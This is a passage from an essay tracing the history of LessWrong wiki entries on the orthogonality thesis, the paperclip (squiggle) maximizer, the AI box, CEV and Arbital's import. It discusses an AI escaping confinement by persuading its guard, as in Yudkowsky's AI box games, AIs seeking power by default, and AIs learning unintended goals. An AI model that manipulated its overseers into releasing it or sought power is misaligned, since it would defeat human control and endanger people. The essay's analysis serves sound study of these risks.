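- No pattern of rewards could train a highly efficient intelligence to pursue $G$.
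- No evolutionary pressure could produce one.

This looks like seven separate absurdities. In the paper, though, Armstrong explained that the later items all follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is. The wiki's editors left that explanation out. If $E(A,G)$ means that $A$ is a highly efficient real-world algorithm with goal $G$, the thesis and its denial are

$$\forall G\;\exists A\;E(A,G)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\exists G\;\forall A\;\neg E(A,G).$$

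The denial is very hard to prove by inspecting algorithms one at a time, because it covers every possible algorithm. But the thesis covers every possible goal, so a single impossible goal refutes it, and the wiki's own example of an agent that wants to be stupid provides one. Once the words "more or less" are restored to the thesis, a denier has to show that the exceptions are common, or that they include the goals people are worried about.

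The item about human society is the most persuasive. If a powerful alien truthfully threatened to destroy the Earth unless we made paperclips, we would become very good at making paperclips. A critic could reply that our final goal would still be survival. Armstrong used a looser test, in which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, and a threatened society would meet it. He also suggested building the threat and the threatened mind into one program. The program as a whole would then pursue paperclips, whatever the mind inside it wanted, and would be just as bad for anyone in its way.

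The wiki briefly mentions another of Armstrong's arguments, about a superintelligent Oracle that does nothing but answer questions truthfully. A human-level AI whose goal was to make paperclips could ask the Oracle which action would produce the most, then take that action. Together they would amount to a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, so anyone who thinks such a maximizer is impossible has to think such an Oracle is impossible too.

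The editors also cited AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward signal it receives. The thesis holds for AIXI by construction, because one can change the reward without changing anything else. This is weak evidence about real machines, since no computer could run AIXI.

Together, these arguments put the burden of proof on someone who says that a highly intelligent AI with bad goals is impossible, but not on someone who says it is unlikely.

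### Possible does not mean likely

The wiki entry on the orthogonality thesis leaves out two caveats, one from Bostrom and one from Armstrong. Bostrom explained in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, might not be easy. Armstrong noted that the first AIs would come from particular teams, using particular methods and aiming at a narrow range of goals. For those teams, he wrote, the thesis was mainly a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

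Bostrom did claim that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand. It is much less clear for a network trained on human writing, because its developers have no easy way to give it a single simple goal either.

The wiki entry links to John Danaher's critique, *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012). Danaher complained that Bostrom never argued for the thesis directly and only defended it against objections. One objection is that a more intelligent agent has more accurate beliefs, including moral ones, and that sincerely believing something is wrong gives the agent a motive not to do it. If so, a sufficiently intelligent AI could not go on wanting to turn people into paperclips.

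Bostrom first replied with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Even if Hume was wrong, Bostrom argued, an AI might have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or a mind so alien that it contained nothing like beliefs. Danaher thought the point about alien minds did little more than restate the thesis. His criticism is fair, because Bostrom assumed that someone could build such a mind to pursue any goal, which is what he needed to show.

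Bostrom and Danaher also disagreed about an imaginary man described by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Bostrom said that this man might be irrational but could still plan superbly. Danaher called the reply a "dubious definitional game", because a superb planner might be unable to sustain such an attitude. Nobody can settle that question by definition, and Danaher doubted that anyone would know the answer until somebody built such an agent.

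Danaher suggested that the case for danger might survive without orthogonality, because that case relies on Bostrom's other thesis, that agents with different final goals tend to seek the same means. This can't be quite right, because the danger would largely disappear if greater intelligence led every AI to the same correct moral beliefs and made it act on them. Danaher allowed for this possibility at the end of the post.

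A more recent objection comes from *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which calls scenarios of AIs developing fatal intermediate goals "highly unrealistic" because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate. In evolved creatures the two are mixed, since what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence and values are independent in real minds. But a wolf's intelligence is mixed with values too, and those values don't benefit the deer it hunts. An AI whose intelligence and values had developed together could still have values that were bad for people.

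The best reply to the objection that "possible does not mean likely" concedes it and defends a weaker claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that training a very capable AI doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or have any aversion to power. If agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, nobody should be extremely confident, before deploying such an AI, that it won't. The paperclip entry claimed much more, that an AGI without human values would destroy us. But the weaker claim is still a good reason to check, since people might not get to correct the mistake.

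### Keeping the AI in a box

The AI box entry was about confining an AI to a computer whose only contact with the world is limited communication with a person. The editors thought a box was unlikely to hold an AGI in the long term, partly because a superintelligence might persuade that person to release it, but they thought boxing might add some safety while people worked on a Friendly AI. The entry's text survives in the revision history on the Alignment Forum, a companion site of LessWrong.

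The wiki's evidence about persuasion came from a role-playing game. One player pretends to be the AI and another its guard, and they talk by text. The AI player wins if the guard voluntarily lets it out. Yudkowsky played the AI twice in 2002, offering Nathan Russell $10 and David McFadzean $20 if they kept him in. He won both games. He later played three more for much larger sums, winning one and losing two. Justin Corwin played 26 games. The wiki's editors reported only that Yudkowsky and Corwin had both won many times, but not always.

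These results shouldn't be combined into one set of 31 games, because the rules differed. Yudkowsky's guards had approached him and had to listen for at least two hours, whereas Corwin approached his own subjects and set no time limit. Yudkowsky wrote most of his rules after the 2002 games, in which the players had agreed on little beyond secrecy and the minimum time. His opponents weren't typical either, since his policy was to play only against people who recommended boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. Even if his five guards had been a random sample, three wins out of five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% (95% confidence interval).

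Most of the AI box conversations remain unpublished. Yudkowsky kept his secret so that onlookers couldn't read them and say that they would have kept the AI in the box. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether the guards changed their minds about the danger, got tired, or stopped taking the game seriously.

A few wins refute the claim that no words could persuade a determined person, at least in a game with little at stake. If a human can sometimes do it, a far more persuasive machine probably could too. The losses are weak evidence against this, since a superintelligence might succeed where Yudkowsky failed. But we can't use these games to estimate how often a real guard would give in, because a real guard would know that the danger was real and might have colleagues to consult. Yudkowsky reasonably called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

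The AI box entry described a hypothetical isolated machine with one human contact, whereas companies in 2026 connect their models to the internet and let them write and run code for many customers.

### How the entries fit together

The three entries form one argument for working on Friendly AI. The orthogonality entry is for readers who expect an intelligent AI to be good, the paperclip entry is for those who think a harmless-sounding goal is safe enough, and the AI box entry is for those who would rather confine the AI. The paperclip entry links to the orthogonality thesis, and the paperclip and AI box entries both link to the page on Unfriendly AI.

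The entries on orthogonality and the AI box don't fit together perfectly. In the LessWrong Wiki entry on orthogonality, the editors object to denying the thesis because, if it were false, nobody could control a sufficiently intelligent AI. But a reader who has just read the AI box entry already expects a superintelligence to escape eventually, and may not find that conclusion so hard to accept.

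## From separate wiki to LessWrong's wiki-tags, 2016 to 2026

By 2016 few people were left to look after the wiki. *History of Less Wrong*, by Deku-shrub, Worley and colleagues, says activity on LessWrong peaked from 2011 to 2013 and was lowest in 2016 and 2017. At its peak the site had over 15,000 page views a day. Around 2013 many of the main writers stopped posting. Some moved to their own blogs, others were busy with new organisations or with the in-person community in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Yudkowsky went back to AI research once MIRI had enough supporters. In 2016 the editors noted that submissions were down and that the wiki had "low traction".

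A complaint on the orthogonality entry's talk page, which survives on LessWrong, shows how this affected the AI entries. On 31 May 2016 an editor called Rmoehn wrote that the entry didn't explain enough for a newcomer to see why the thesis made sense. Rmoehn didn't want to repair the entry and proposed sending readers to Arbital's page on the thesis instead. Arbital was a separate explanation site where Yudkowsky was writing long articles on alignment. Nobody did anything similar to what Rmoehn proposed for more than seven years.

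A new team relaunched LessWrong on new software in 2017, but the wiki stayed on MediaWiki at its old address for another three years.

### The import of September 2020

In 2020 the old wiki still got about 2,000 page views a day. By then the new LessWrong had tags, which are labels that users attach to posts, and each tag had a page with room for an article. If the old entries became pages like these, they would appear in the site's search, and readers could preview them by hovering over a link. The team also hoped that people on an active site would keep the text up to date, and that visitors who arrived at an old entry would then read the rest of LessWrong.

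Ruby, a member of the team, went through the roughly 600 pages of the old wiki and decided what to do with each. The import included 573 pages and 266,000 words, or about 464 words a page. The page count is slightly higher than the 564 articles reported on the old front page, probably because the import included administrative pages that MediaWiki doesn't count as articles. Ruby's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki* lists three routes.

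| Route | Pages | AI entries that took it | Can users attach it to posts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged with an existing tag | 111 | Paperclip Maximizer, Orthogonality Thesis, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, AI Boxing | Yes |
| New tag | 76 | Intelligence Explosion, Seed AI | Yes |
| Wiki-only page | 386 | Friendly AI, Unfriendly AI, Nanny AI, Utility Indifference | No |

A seed AI is built to improve itself. A nanny AI would watch over humanity and hold back dangerous technology for a while. Utility indifference is a way of designing an AI so that it has no preference about whether some event happens, such as people switching it off.

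Ruby gave three reasons for making a page wiki-only: the concept wasn't notable enough, it overlapped heavily with another, or the page wasn't about a concept in the usual sense. Ruby wanted one tag for each cluster of similar ideas, so that people labelling a post would not have to choose between near-synonyms. Friendly Artificial Intelligence is wiki-only, so its page changes only when somebody edits it, whereas a tag page also collects new posts as people label them.

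To merge an old entry with a tag, the team first copied the entry's revision history into the tag's history, placing it before the tag's own revisions. Somebody then had to read both texts and combine them by hand. Until then, visitors saw only the tag's text, and the old entry was in the history.

Joined histories are easy to misread because the software displays each revision by comparing it with the one before. Where the last revision from the old wiki meets the first revision of the tag, the software compares two unrelated texts, so the old entry can appear as one large deletion although nobody deleted anything. By contrast, a finished merge in the paperclip history, made by the contributor Multicore with the note "Merge with old wiki", adds 5,076 characters and removes 381 because it restored most of the old text.

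Readers soon noticed gaps. One pointed out that the entry "Adversarial process" was missing, and Ruby could not see why and agreed to import it. A reader also complained that merging had hidden the more detailed parts of some entries, such as a discussion of manipulative technology in "Dark Arts" (LessWrong's name for unfair persuasion). This reader wanted separate wiki-only pages for the longer material. The team preferred to keep everything about a topic on one page, however long, and thought that most of the missing text had just not been merged yet.

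That was a fair answer at the time, because 75 merges were still outstanding, and volunteers later finished them. But the team had promised to preserve all substantive content, and when anyone can edit a page, only its revision history can preserve that content for long. The orthogonality entry later lost all its old text.

### Friendly AI gets a warning label

After the import, editors put a notice at the top of the Friendly AI page rather than doing a major rewrite. In it, they described the 2014 content as "severely outdated" and stated that researchers replaced "friendly AI" with "AI alignment" from around 2015. According to the revision history of the LessWrong Wiki entry, someone later added that the new term is itself "the subject of much debate".

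The notice is right about the vocabulary, but "Friendly AI" and "alignment" mean different things. A Friendly AI was a finished product, while alignment is a research problem that also applies to weaker systems, including the models that companies sell now. The 2014 entry mostly left such systems to a different field, machine ethics, so replacing one term with the other throughout would not bring the entry up to date. The notice also doesn't identify which claims have aged badly. The old talk page survived the move, and its 2009 arguments about luck and the capital F now appear as a comment in the page's discussion.

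### From paperclips to squiggles

The paperclip entry changed much more. After the merge it still credited Bostrom's 2003 paper with the first description. The revision history in Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* shows that Raymond Arnold, a member of the LessWrong team, then rewrote it in two edits. The first edit traced the idea to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003. The second credited Yudkowsky alone, for a message to the Extropians mailing list, and removed the year. A claim that Yudkowsky came first needs a date that anyone can check, as Bostrom's paper has.

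Arnold also changed the moral of the story. According to the new historical note, many people had taken the story to be about humans who tell an AI to make paperclips and get exactly what they asked for. Alignment researchers call this an outer alignment failure. The note describes the intended lesson as an inner alignment failure, in which people aim for one goal and the AI ends up with another that looks arbitrary to them.

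Suppose $V$ is what people want, $R$ is the score they use to train an AI, and $U$ is the goal it has after training. In an outer failure, the score is wrong and the AI learns it faithfully, so $U=R$ but $R\neq V$. In an inner failure, $U\neq R$, which can happen even if $R=V$.

For example, engineers might reward a robot for reaching the exit of a maze. If the exit is next to a green lamp in every training maze, a robot whose goal is to reach the exit and one whose goal is to reach green lamps both get full marks, and the engineers can't tell them apart by their scores. If the engineers then move the lamp to a different corner, the second robot walks past the exit to reach it. The robot can therefore learn the wrong goal even though the engineers rewarded the right thing. A "squiggle" is a tiny molecular shape, perhaps like a paperclip, that happens to satisfy such an accidental goal perfectly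 and means nothing to anybody.

The older text gives this reading little support. Its editors never mentioned training, or an AI that learns something other than what its makers intended. They wrote that human life and joy "are not specified as goals", and that a safe AI would have to be programmed with human values or with the ability to infer them, which is how people describe writing a goal down. Their example of an AI that is told to eliminate cancer and does so by killing everyone is a plain outer failure. But the old entry mostly left open how the AI got its goal, because its point, which holds under either reading, was that a clever agent could have such a goal at all.

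Arnold's second edit made the note more accurate. The first version gave the inner failure as the original lesson, while the second attributes that claim to Yudkowsky with the words "Yudkowsky has since stated". Yudkowsky can report what he had in mind, but his account doesn't settle what Bostrom or the volunteers who wrote the wiki meant. The rewrite also left some sentences that fit only the old story. The opening still warns about "apparently innocuous values", which describes making paperclips but not filling the universe with molecular squiggles.

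One reader objected on LessWrong that the new name might spread awareness of squiggle maximization but made no sense "epistemically", since the two names had different meanings and implications. This seems right. A second page would have let readers compare the two ideas, but after the rename, someone who looks up the famous example reads about a different one. Another reader asked whether every AI with an inner failure must be a squiggle maximizer. An AI can have an inner failure without being one. The robot that likes green lamps has the wrong goal, but it might have other goals too, and nothing in the example makes it pursue this one without limit.

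Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, corrected the entry's conclusion on 5 April 2023. In the old version, any future AGI had to have human values as its terminal value, or it would destroy us. Greenblatt limited this to an AGI "with full power over the lightcone", meaning everything it could ever reach, and replaced "destroy us" with destroying most of the future's potential from a human point of view. Greenblatt also changed the requirement to values sufficiently close to human ones, but added that seemingly small deviations could lose most of the value.

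The entry had also stated flatly that human values don't emerge by themselves in an optimization process. Greenblatt changed this to "seem unlikely to" and added a footnote saying that capable minds might conceivably converge on the same morality in practice. In a comment, Greenblatt explained that human values are a small target among all possible minds, but not such a small one among humans or even evolved creatures. These edits removed the entry's worst exaggeration, because the rule no longer covers an AGI that people can still overrule. They were still the latest changes in a copy of LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer* current as of April 2026.

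### Arbital arrives

Arbital's developers had hoped it would succeed Wikipedia but gave up on it in 2017. The website slowly broke down until people could no longer log in. In February 2025, the LessWrong team and MIRI moved its public articles to LessWrong. The announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, estimates that Yudkowsky alone had written about a quarter of a million words for Arbital, mostly about alignment. That is nearly as much as all contributors to the old wiki wrote combined.

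Anyone could edit the old wiki, but the team set a "substantially higher bar" for changes to the best Arbital pages, especially those in one author's voice. The team also introduced lenses, which are tabs on a page that hold different accounts of the same subject. In the discussion, a supporter of the feature said that people who rewrite a wiki page usually meet resistance from whoever wrote the last version. Nesov had reverted Davis's definition of Friendly AI in this way. With lenses, Davis could have published a rival version beside the original, and readers could have moved it to the front by liking it.

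On at least one imported page the tabs had the names "LW Wiki" and "Arbital". The paperclip maximizer, CEV and the orthogonality thesis each ended up with two separate pages instead. Arbital's short page on the first still has the title "Paperclip maximizer". Its AI counts how long each paperclip lasts as well as how many there are, so its utility is

$$U=\sum_i t_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the lifetime of paperclip $i$ in seconds. Ten paperclips that last a year are worth the same as one that lasts ten years. For more detail Yudkowsky sent readers to the old wiki's entry, and at least one of the old wiki's addresses now shows the squiggle text.

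### Two accounts of CEV

The CEV page that users attach to posts still has the old wiki's account, including the diamond in box B and the two problems of difficulty and convergence. It no longer includes the false statement that Yudkowsky soon considered CEV obsolete. Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, made the latest edit to the page on 17 April 2026, a few hours before publishing the post "Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad". The page now mentions that people often use "CEV" for what an idealized version of a single person would want, as Habryka's title does.

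According to Arbital's account of CEV, also on the Alignment Forum, if AGI was twenty years away or less, Yudkowsky wanted the first AI to do one limited job that removes the immediate danger. He wanted everyone to agree in advance on CEV as the next step. The old page omits this, so a reader could easily think that he wanted to start with CEV.

He also changed his answer to the problem of a selfish majority. In 2004 he had refused to rule out such an outcome in the code. On Arbital he imagined that 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would approve of creating artificial people and hurting them. He suggested running CEV for everyone, then checking the result against the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated wills that would act alone and without caring about others. If that failed too,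 the AI would not go ahead. This protects a decent minority but gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

In 2023 Yudkowsky added an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one way of combining people's wishes. Under Bostrom's "parliamentary model", delegates bargain and can spend their influence on the matters they care about most. If bargaining fails, a delegate picked at random becomes dictator. Cederborg noticed that this rewards people who sincerely want others to suffer. Suppose they make up 1% of the population, and that the hell they would create is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. An ordinary delegate can then expect

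$$0.99\times 1+0.01\times(-100)=-0.01$$

if the talks fail. That is worse than zero, so ordinary delegates would accept a deal in which they got nothing, and the 1% could take the entire future. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to carry out CEV.

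### Arbital's orthogonality thesis replaces the wiki's

For the orthogonality thesis, editors eventually did what Rmoehn had suggested and went further, replacing the old article with Arbital's. They did this between 19 November 2023 and 24 April 2024, roughly a year before the rest of Arbital arrived. Arbital's "strong form" of the thesis had denied any extra difficulty in "creating" an intelligent agent to pursue a goal, beyond the difficulty of working out how to achieve the goal. According to the revision list on LessWrong's wiki, Yudkowsky changed "creating" to "the existence of" on 19 November 2023. The LessWrong Wiki revision that replaced the old text has the later wording, and the new text was in place by 24 April 2024. The copying was a little careless. Mathematical symbols came out as the word "null", and a reader had to ask what the "policy null" was.

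The old entry allowed "any combination" of intelligence and goal, then listed exceptions. Arbital's version limits the thesis to goals that an agent could work out how to pursue. Its test is to imagine aliens offering us a fortune to achieve the goal. We could make paperclips for them, but we couldn't make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, so the thesis doesn't require an agent with that goal to succeed. The weak form is only that, for each workable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent needs no special flaw or blind spot to keep pursuing that goal.

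This is a clear improvement. The new text also separates what is possible from what developers will do, which the old entry did not do. The thesis leaves open whether anyone would want to build a paperclip maximizer. Yudkowsky's edit of November 2023 helps here too, because an agent might be possible and still be very hard to create by any method engineers have.

Yudkowsky's first argument is that if a million bits describe a mind, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible minds, and a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. One commenter replied that this was like expecting some integer to have two different prime factorizations because there are so many integers, which mathematicians have proved impossible. Yudkowsky accepted that the argument proves too much by itself and relied on later ones, such as that agents tend to protect their goals. He illustrated this with Gandhi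 refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people. Another commenter pointed out that wanting to keep one's goals doesn't guarantee being able to, and that people choose to get educated and married knowing that both can change their values.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence far too high. Agents with complicated goals, Christiano argued, might have to spend slightly more effort pursuing them than agents with simple ones. The goals at a disadvantage would more likely be human values than paperclips, so a failure of orthogonality could be bad news. A small disadvantage would not matter much in Christiano's rough model, in which the more productive of two projects takes over the world. If productivity typically varies by a factor of two, a project that is 5% less efficient still wins with probability

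$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 0.95}{\sqrt{2}\,\ln 2}\right)\approx 0.48,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Christiano worried more that people would estimate a method to be 10% as effective as its rival when the true figure was 0.0001%.

In late November 2026 the orthogonality page on LessWrong's wiki still had Arbital's text, nearly the same as on the separate page imported in 2025. The September copy of the LessWrong wiki page also had parts of the article that Yudkowsky never finished, including an empty section headed "Arguments pro" and a note to himself to write about moral internalism, the view that recognising what is right motivates an agent to do it.
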